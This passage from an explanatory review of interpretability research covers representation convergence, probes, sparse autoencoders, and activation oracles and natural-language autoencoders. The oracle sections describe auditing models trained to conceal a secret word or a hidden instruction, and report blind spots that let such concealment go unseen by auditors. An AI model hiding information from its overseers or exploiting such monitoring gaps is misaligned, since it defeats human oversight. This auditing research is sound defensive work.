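| dog 0, wolf 1, cat 3, lion 4, car 100, van 101, ship 103, ferry 104 | dog 0, cat 1, wolf 3, lion 4, car 100, ship 101, van 103, ferry 104 | 0 | 0.999 |

In the first row, every item has the same closest neighbour in both models, but the four groups are in a different order. In the second row, both models separate animals from vehicles, but no item has the same closest neighbour in both.

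Huh and colleagues tried CKA first and found only a very weak trend. They preferred comparing nearest neighbours, partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

### How much similarity arises by chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) identified two ways in which larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. First, greater width raises CKA even when embeddings are unrelated. With 1,024 inputs and embeddings made of unrelated random numbers, CKA averages about 0.11 if each embedding has 128 entries and about 0.5 if it has 1,024. Width doesn't affect the chance level of neighbour overlap, which is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the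 highest score, so deeper models have more chances for a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both with a permutation test. They shuffled the captions so that each picture had the wrong one, recalculated all the layer comparisons and recorded the highest score. They repeated this many times to set a threshold τ that mismatched data exceed only about 5% of the time. A raw score s becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

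Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures. The correction lowered the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no similarity after the correction. More capable language models therefore shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the distances to those neighbours did not match more closely. Gröger and colleagues proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on shared neighbours. It is weaker than the Platonic one, since models with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours.

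In April, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) also questioned comparisons based on nearest neighbours. Among only 1,024 pictures, the ten closest to a photograph of a car may include anything with wheels. With millions to choose from, a vision model can find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions that mention the same make of car. The team kept the original 1,024 inputs as queries but let the models draw neighbours from a larger collection. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap between their ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection reached 15 million. This is still far above chance, but it means only about one shared neighbour for every twelve queries. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so the fall isn't just a property of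 the measure.

When k grew in proportion to the collection, the score for vision and language stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, which suggests that missing information doesn't fully explain the difference.

One of their own results complicates this division into coarse and fine, because it shows that the models' disagreement isn't confined to fine detail. They compared how vision and language models rank all the distances between pictures in a standard set of labelled photographs. Agreement was 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models, but it rose to 77–85% within a single class, such as one breed of dog.

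The team also tested whether the trend continued in newer language models. It partly did when they measured ability by text prediction or common-sense sentence completion. When they used tests of reasoning and knowledge instead, similarity to the vision model levelled off, and the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity less accurately than the newer models' average did.

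### What do the models share?

Two later papers tried to explain the shared neighbours. In May, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggested that models share a list of which attributes each object has. In their account, an embedding is a weighted sum of a few attribute directions plus noise. The attributes depend only on the object, while the directions and weights depend on the model.

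Suppose two models represent a dog and a wolf as furry, four-legged animals, but one gives most weight to "furry" and the other to "animal". The dog and the wolf are close together in both models because they share all three attributes, but their distances from a fur coat or a fish differ between the models. Bangachev and colleagues prove that when the noise and the overlap between attribute directions are small enough, two objects that share enough attributes must be close together, and any two objects that are close must share some attributes.

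The study tested the idea on 30 sets of embeddings from text, image and combined models. It trained a sparse autoencoder on each set to find its attributes, then measured neighbour overlap using those attributes instead of the original embeddings. The overlap usually rose, especially between models of different kinds. Subtracting each model's average embedding also raised the overlap for every pair. In a separate experiment with single English words, models agreed more about common words than rare ones. The shortfall in agreement was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, which is how random error normally shrinks with more data.

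These results make it plausible that similar attributes produce similar neighbours, but they don't show that the attributes mean the same thing in each model. The largest model also had only about 4 billion parameters. Bangachev and colleagues also doubt the argument from co-occurrence. An embedding with at most 4,096 entries can match a co-occurrence table for billions of items only if the table has a very simple structure, and the researchers know of no evidence that it does.

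*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) pointed out that the February comparison had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper added the missing combination, a global measure that ignores exact distances, by counting the links that two models' minimum spanning trees had in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs.

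For the same 204 pairs of models, this score also rose with model size after the permutation correction. Its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. You et al. then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight the more its length differed between the models. At the second most lenient of their five settings, a 10% difference cut the weight to 0.39, and the local and global scores fell to 39% and 35% of their original values. At a setting ten times as strict, both fell to about 6%, and the growth with model size also weakened. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, at both local and global scales, but converge much less on the distances between them.

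The global half of this conclusion is less secure than it looks, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues found in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that such links made up about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this agreement grew with model size.

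### Can the correction hide a real trend?

Shi and colleagues also challenged the February result itself. The chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer, and is highest in layers whose activations vary in many directions. Researchers set the threshold by shuffling the captions and taking the highest score from any layer, so it mostly reflects those layers, even if the highest real score came from a different one. For example, a small model with a raw score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10 would have a corrected score of 0.22, while a larger model with a raw score of 0.35 and a threshold of 0.25 would have a corrected score of 0.13. The correction would reverse the trend.

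They measured this effect in four families of language models. The trend in the table is the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend in Pythia remained after correction because its raw scores rose faster than the threshold. Neighbour overlap has the same chance level in every layer, and correction changed its trends by no more than 0.06 in any family. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the CKA trend had the same sign before and after correction in all four families.

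This makes global convergence an open question again. Two of the families had only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. On LLaMA-1, correcting each pair of layers before taking the highest score reversed the trend, although Shi and colleagues had predicted it wouldn't. The trends can also depend on a routine choice in preparing the data, even for neighbour overlap, which had passed every permutation test. The original method trims extreme activation values. Without trimming, the trends in BLOOMZ's middle layer changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap.

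Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in overlap that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to scale, because with k fixed, a larger collection tests agreement over shorter distances. In their experiment, overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images. Overlap between language models that differed only in their random starting points hardly changed. This fits the April result well, since vision and language models agree less over short distances.

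### The world, or human records of it?

In Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026), Phillip Isola, senior author of the 2024 paper, explained the similarity by saying that images and text are "both shadows of the same world". Models trained on the same data could become similar by learning its quirks, so similarity between an image model and a text model is better evidence for a common cause outside the data.

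That common cause could still be human, since people chose what to photograph, took the photographs and wrote the captions. Alexei Efros, a co-author of the April paper, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design, and that people visit art museums because a catalogue leaves things out.

Critics of the stronger reading add that similar low-level features, such as edge detectors, are unsurprising because they are close to the best way to encode any natural image, but that nothing similar guarantees a single best way to distinguish trees from shrubs. A defender can reply that enough varied data, from satellite images to protein structures, would force models towards one description. The critics answer that people also designed the instruments that collect those data, and that physics uses different variables at different scales,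 which don't always combine into a single description.

Common training practices may also contribute. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of simple linear networks to compress and reconstruct the same kind of data. These networks can undo any invertible linear change to the embedding at the output. Without a penalty on large weights, none of 48 pairs met the researchers' standards for similar neighbours, distances or CKA, however much data they used. With the usual penalty, weight decay, pairs reliably met all three standards from about 4,000 examples. The data were the same in both cases, so the similarity came from the training method.

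The training objective can also make two models differ in geometry, even when they learn from the same world with unlimited data. Shi and colleagues proved, in an idealised model, that two common contrastive objectives lead to distances that have the same order but different values. At one setting, the ratio between two squared distances is 2 under the first objective and 1.37 under the second.

Huh and colleagues acknowledged some of this, noting that researchers often aim for human-like systems and favour designs that suit the available hardware, and that robotics had not shown the same convergence. So far, the experiments in this dispute have used photographs, video, audio recordings and human language, which can't separate the two explanations. A better test would compare models, preferably with different architectures and objectives, trained on measurements that people had not selected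 or described.

Even then, similarity scores couldn't show what a model's internal states represent, Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML*. They rely on a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light activates the same state as a dog, the state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "dog or badly lit horse" and always be right. The similarity score between two models that both respond this way would be the same under either interpretation. Landau and Keren think that what the state represents depends on what the rest of the system uses it for, which researchers could investigate by tracing its effects inside the network. In their view, the similarity found so far supports only the claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

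### Consequences for translation

If the Platonic hypothesis were exactly true, translation would be easy. Two models with the same dot products between all their embeddings differ only by a rotation, which researchers could calculate from enough paired data. Huh and colleagues suggested that convergence might even make paired data unnecessary.

Shared neighbours can only narrow the search for a match, not locate it exactly. To find the caption for a new photograph, one could take the captioned photographs closest to it in the vision model, then look for a caption close to their captions in the language model. In the first row of the dog-and-wolf table, all the neighbours agree, yet the best linear map from one model to the other has almost no predictive value. In 136 pairs of real vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that allowing any stretch of the distances that preserved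 their order explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a linear adjustment did.

If shared human data explains why models agree, that also limits where a translation can be trusted. Models may agree about dogs and beaches because people have photographed and described them so often, and agree much less about things that people have rarely recorded or can't recognise, such as the thief's fake diamond. Two models could give that footage all the same neighbours even if only one of them represents the theft.

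## Can human concepts be found in a model, and can a model's own concepts be named?

Similarity scores compare whole models, so they can't show whether or where a particular model represents "dog". To find out, researchers can look for a human concept in the model's activations, or break the activations into parts and look for a human word for each part.

### From a human concept to a direction

To look for the concept "dog" in a network, a researcher labels photographs by whether they show a dog and records the network's activation h for each one. A linear probe computes w·h + b, and training adjusts the weights w and the number b until the result is positive for dogs and negative for everything else. The weights define a direction in the activations, often called a concept vector. A quicker method subtracts the average activation without dogs from the average with dogs. If the average is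 (4, 5) with dogs and (1, 5) without, the concept vector is (3, 0).

A probe can be accurate because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of 45 labels to every word in the vocabulary, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe has to memorise the label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

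| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe is 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task, but it can also learn an almost arbitrary labelling. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo.

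Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity may be easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe memorise.

Control accuracy therefore depends partly on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a probe learns random labels without help from the network. Its method, which prompts the model instead of adding a classifier, scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. By that measure, it was the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

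Researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. Early states lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes in its main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

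None of these controls would separate "dog" from "collar" in data where every dog wears one.

### Information the network doesn't use

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode a property. The network may still not use that property. Suppose an activation contains two numbers, the second tracks "dog" perfectly, and later layers read only the first. A probe could detect "dog" perfectly from the second number, but setting that number to zero would not change the output. Activations that preserve most of a photograph will preserve many facts that the network never needs.

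To test whether a model uses a concept, researchers have to change the activations and watch the output, as they do in causal abstraction. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) compares several directions for truth in a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. If the model uses a direction, adding it to the activations should make the model's answers more truthful. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness was 25.7% with no change and 25.8% with a random direction. It rose to 27.0% when the direction was a probe's weights, and to 28.8% when it was the difference between the average activations for true and false answers.

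The direction a probe learns for reading a concept may therefore not be the best one for changing it. But the gains were small with either direction, and the comparison isn't entirely fair because the difference of averages also disturbed the model's other predictions more, with a KL divergence of 0.27 against 0.06.

### How much variety fixes a concept?

Rajendran and colleagues also prove a theorem about how many differently selected datasets are needed to identify a concept. They assume that an unknown function turns a hidden list of numbers, z, into each photograph, and that different lists never produce the same photograph. A concept is a direction, a, in the space of these lists, and t = a·z measures how strongly a photograph shows it. Researchers have one general dataset and several filtered ones, for instance photographs chosen for a certain degree of redness. The filtering has normally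 distributed errors of size σ.

With a single concept, the log-odds that a photograph came from a dataset filtered for the value b, and not from the general one, are

−(t − b)² / (2σ²) + constant.

With one filtered dataset, we can't distinguish a photograph slightly redder than b from one that is less red by the same amount. A second dataset, filtered for a different value b′, resolves this. Subtracting its log-odds from those of the first cancels t² and leaves t(b − b′)/σ² plus a constant, which determines t except for its scale and zero point. Identifying one concept therefore requires three datasets, the general one and two filtered ones.

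Typically, n + 2 datasets are enough to recover n concepts. Five concepts need about seven datasets, even if the hidden list has 1,000 entries. Most earlier theorems are about recovering the whole list and would require about 1,000 datasets.

For any two concepts, the datasets must also include at least one filtered for the first but not the second, and another filtered for the second but not the first. A researcher studying dogs and collars would need photographs selected for dogs, with or without collars, and photographs selected for collars on any wearer, rather than just more photographs of dogs in collars.

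In simulations with two to four concepts, the recovered values explained 94–99% of the variation in the true ones. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) obtain a similar guarantee without assuming a particular form for the concepts or the function, provided the classes of data are diverse enough. If the classes are diverse enough for only some of the concepts, the guarantee covers those.

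These theorems concern what someone could learn from unlimited data, and they don't locate a concept inside an existing network. Rajendran and colleagues suggest that language models have already learned suitable representations because their training data are so varied, but they assume this and don't test it.

### From the model's activations to human words

A probe can only find concepts that someone thought to label. Sparse autoencoders need no labels because they learn from the activations alone. They assume that a network represents many more concepts than its activation vectors have dimensions, but that only a few of these concepts apply to any one input.

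For an activation x, the encoder computes a much longer list of feature strengths, z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. The standard training loss is the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises active features. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. A popular variant called TopK drops the second term, keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

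The features that minimise the loss aren't always the ones a person would choose. Suppose a tree adds (3, 0) to the activation, a pavement adds (0, 4), and λ is 0.1. Separate features for the two have strengths 3 and 4, so together they add 0.7 to the loss. A single feature for "tree beside a pavement", pointing along (0.6, 0.8), needs a strength of 5 and adds only 0.5. If trees and pavements always appear together, the merged feature therefore gives a lower loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no method based on reconstruction can reliably separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions. Photographs of trees without pavements would favour separate features.

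Researchers used to name each feature by reading the passages that activated it most strongly, but there are now too many features for that. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. For each of 200 features, a second language model read up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly and wrote a description, such as "sentiment terms". Another copy of the second model then used the description to predict which of 100 new passages activated the feature. Half of the passages did, so random guessing would give a score of 0.5.

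### Are the features the model's own units?

If features are the units that a network computes with, retraining the autoencoder should find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders to be as similar as possible, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

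Autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features each, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one autoencoder appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865, but its closest match in another run had a similarity of about 0.1. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up the activations but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

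Defenders have replied that the instability is smaller, or less harmful, than these figures suggest. In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reported a consistency of 0.80 for TopK autoencoders with suitable design choices. This score is an average correlation between matched features, so it isn't directly comparable with the 30%.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. They compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test than Paulo and Belrose's. Deleting the stable features damaged the reconstruction far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation.

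The unstable features rarely recurred individually across runs, but together they occupied nearly the same subspace each time, much as two people can describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. The 80 unrelated features recurred almost every time, while the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. A name for one axis in such a plane reflects the random seed as much as the network. More training reduced the share of unstable features in GPT-2, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

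Smaller training sets make the problem worse, but checking how well an autoencoder rebuilds activations can miss this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference version trained on 500 million tokens. With one popular design, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens rebuilt the activations almost as well as the reference but shared only 2% of its features. With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 29%.

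The most ambitious defence holds that true units exist and that larger autoencoders find more of them. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) suppose that every activation is a sum of at most K "atomic" features whose directions are distinct enough. If the inputs cover enough of the possible combinations of these features, no other set of the same size can describe every activation exactly using at most K features at a time. Any smaller set would need at least 2K features for some inputs. The theory also predicts that a small autoencoder will find the most common atomic features and that larger ones will keep them.

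Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that produce text embeddings. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a match in each of the five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which depends heavily on the data. The results are encouraging, but a direction could persist even if the model never uses it. They also acknowledge that their uniqueness theorem doesn't prove that atoms exist.

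### Good labels for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. Although these models had learned nothing, features from the larger ones often received label scores close to those of features from trained models. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared.

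A likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which word it received, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "percent" and a labeller can describe it correctly. Features of the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, while features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words. The average label score doesn't capture this difference.

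Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They kept each feature's direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. The label score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 after ordinary training, and the score on a test of editing facts through the features was 0.73, compared with 0.72. But this constraint still leaves a lot of room for learning, because 36% of a direction's squared length can change. When they fixed the directions completely, the explained variance of one autoencoder design fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score of another fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6.

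Their test with known answers is harder to dismiss. They built artificial activations with 100 entries from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common features, as Peng and colleagues' theory predicts, so they are likely to miss concepts that matter but rarely come up.

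The stability of a network's features is a better sign of whether the network has been trained than their label scores are. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, but many features still had good labels.

### Can a label stand in for a feature?

If a label fully captured a feature, someone could use it to predict when the feature would be active and how strongly. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose work, tested this on Gemma 2 9B using an autoencoder with 131,000 features, about 50 of which are active at once. A language model read a short text and a label, then judged whether the feature was active at the last word.

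The language model recognised 42% of the active features and about 90% of the inactive ones. With 131,000 features, a 10% error rate on the inactive ones would produce about 13,000 false alarms, compared with about 21 correct detections. EleutherAI estimated that the labels would have to rule out at least 99.9% of the inactive features. Predictions of how strongly a feature was active had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the true values. A larger language model recognised only 44% of the active features. Telling the original model how well each label had scored in earlier tests raised its share to 58%.

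In preliminary trials, replacing the whole encoder with labels almost completely destroyed the language model's performance. Labels did better by a less demanding standard, identifying most of the strongly active features. That may be enough for a person who wants a rough idea of what a passage activates in the model, but not for an auditor who has to be sure that a rare feature was inactive.

### Concepts that people lack

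Some features may be hard to label because they represent concepts people don't have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in PNAS in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess without human games and plays far better than any person.

Schut et al. searched AlphaZero's activations for directions that explained its plans. For each concept, they found the vector with the smallest sum of absolute entries that scored positions along AlphaZero's preferred line of play above those along a worse one. They kept only concepts that were both novel and teachable. A concept was novel if it contained information found in the activations for AlphaZero's games but not in those for human games. It was teachable if another AI system that lacked the concept played better on new positions after learning from examples of it.

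Four top grandmasters, including former world champions, tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and tried further positions, where all four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. In one example, most players would capture a pawn with the rook on the kingside, but AlphaZero retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board.

The study had only four players, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. It also compared each player with their own earlier performance, so practice may explain part of the gain. And choosing the same moves doesn't prove that a grandmaster acquired the same concept, since a looser rule such as "consider quiet regrouping moves" might have worked on many of the positions. Still, the result suggests that people can learn something useful from a direction that nobody has named. Schut and colleagues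 didn't need a name because they relied on the players to generalise from examples.

John Hewitt, who had introduced control tasks, later proposed with Robert Geirhos and Been Kim that people and models should coin new words for such concepts. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), they added a new word to a language model's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding. Their first examples were a word that controlled the length of answers and one that made answers more varied.

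A follow-up from the same year, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for concepts such as flattery and wrong answers, then asked the model to define them. To check a definition, the researchers put it into a prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. Some definitions passed even though they contained words that people saw as unrelated to the concept, which the researchers call machine-only synonyms. A definition can therefore work for the model without helping people understand the concept. These experiments mostly used concepts that people already had, so they are stronger evidence that a new word can convey a known concept to a model than that it can help people learn a concept they don't yet have.

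### A missing concept or a wrong division?

When nobody can label a feature, the cause may be how the autoencoder divided the activations. Peng and colleagues found a feature in a 4,096-feature autoencoder that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. People have a concept for each of these, but not one that covers all three. In the 131,072-feature version, separate features responded to the different meanings, and each was easier to describe.

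A poor label may also be due to the labeller. EleutherAI's labels worked much less well when a feature was weakly active, and a label based only on the examples that activate a feature most strongly may describe just part of what the feature responds to.

Retraining the autoencoder helps distinguish these cases. If an unlabelled feature disappears with a new seed, or splits into nameable parts in a larger autoencoder, it more likely lacks a label because of how the autoencoder divided the model's activity. A feature that persists, and that changes the model's behaviour when researchers alter it, is a better candidate for a concept that people lack, especially if people can learn from examples to predict when it will be active. None of these experiments applied all the checks to the same features.

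Even a feature that passes and has a clear label could be two concepts merged into one, because concepts that always occur together in the data will merge the same way in every run.

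## Can a model's activations be translated into plain language?

A feature's label is short and has to cover every input that activates the feature, so it leaves out most of what a single activation contains. Some researchers have therefore trained language models to describe individual activations in ordinary sentences. An activation oracle is trained on examples with known answers to answer questions about an activation. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question, and is trained by translating activations into words and back.

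### Asking questions about an activation

In *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target, which is the model under study. A researcher uses it as follows:

1. Run the target on a text and record its activations at one layer, for one or more tokens.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer's number, a placeholder for each recorded activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
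3. Let the oracle process this prompt through its second layer, then add one recorded activation at each placeholder.
4. Let the oracle finish and read its answer.

If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the recorded one, the oracle continues with

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), then h has length 5, so the formula shrinks v to (0, 5) and gives h′ = (3, 9). The oracle receives the direction of v but not its original length, so it can accept activations from different layers, even though their typical lengths vary.

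The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about an instruction that the target received before a conversation, such as to talk like a pirate. Others are yes-no questions made from existing classification datasets. In the largest group, roughly 600,000 examples, the task is to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. Researchers can produce any number of examples of this last kind from ordinary text.

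All of these answers come from texts that the unmodified target has read. An auditor has the harder task of finding out what later training has put into a model's weights. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on models that play Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Other models had learned to decode a hidden instruction, follow it and never reveal it. On these, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. It matched or beat the best earlier interpretability method on all four auditing tasks. On three of them, it also matched or beat the best method that uses only a model's outputs, such as getting the model to complete the sentence "The secret is".

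In another test, the researchers taught models six facts about each of 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle only the activations for a sentence containing a person's name. Oracles for open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, answered 35% correctly.

These results show that oracles can generalise well beyond their training questions, but most of the answers were still wrong. The oracle also gives the auditor no sign that an answer is a guess, because it was not trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that some oracles' stated confidence is a poor predictor of whether their answers are right.

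A later test of the released oracles, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, was more discouraging. A grading model judged 49.4% of the answers vague or generic. When the target did arithmetic without writing out its reasoning, the oracle kept predicting "10" or "12", even when the correct answer was −8,369. In another experiment, the target wrote a neutral phrase such as "That means we only need to", once while solving a complete problem and once while solving one with a missing measurement. The oracle gave the same verdict on both in 53 of 54 cases, and it never identified the missing measurement.

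When the experimenters pushed the target's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle did detect the change before it was visible in the text. But any single success is hard to interpret, because an oracle can infer the nearby words from an activation and answer from those. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to discourage this by training on questions about how a model's reasoning will continue.

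### Blind spots

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) found that, in the Taboo game, an oracle reads a suspect model worse if it has trained on that model's own activations. Where the effect was clearest, an oracle trained on the original model recovered the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a Taboo model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret.

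The blind spot was specific to the concept. An oracle trained on a model hiding "leaf" had trouble reporting "leaf" but could still report "moon", even when one model was hiding both. A linear probe could still detect the secret word in the oracle's own activations, so the information was present but the oracle failed to output it. Instead, it often gave a wrong word with high confidence.

Bersia and Gaintseva used one model with 8 billion parameters and five secret words, so they could not say how common such blind spots are. The blind spots may arise because a concept present in every training activation never helps the oracle distinguish between answers, so the oracle learns to ignore it. An auditor who relied on such an oracle would get no sign that anything was missing.

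### Translating into words and back

Oracles need training questions with known answers, which researchers don't have for most of what a model represents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by using a round-trip test as the training signal. Their method starts with three copies of a language model:

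- The target stays fixed and supplies an activation h, which the researchers scale to length 1.
- The verbaliser receives h in place of one word in a fixed prompt and writes a text z, usually a few short paragraphs.
- The reconstructor reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the activation. It is a copy of the model cut off after the layer that h came from, with a linear output stage added.

The loss is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖². The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the loss to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.6 and the reconstructor's loss is 0.18, the fraction is 1 − 0.18/0.6 = 0.7.

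An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never processed a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. They then train the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this training, the reconstructions explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

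Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, then improves the descriptions. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write descriptions like those that gave the most accurate reconstructions. The reconstructor trains on the new descriptions at the same time. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting far from its original style. By the end of training, the reconstructions explain 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

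This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, the text sometimes became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The warm start makes the text readable, but it also teaches the verbaliser to write what an outside observer would guess, which is how a human simulator behaves. Chalnev (2026) had independently built almost the same system, and *Cycle consistent activation oracles* reports that its descriptions were often plausible but usually guesses about the surrounding text.

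The method also requires a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every activation is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### Editing a description to change a model's behaviour

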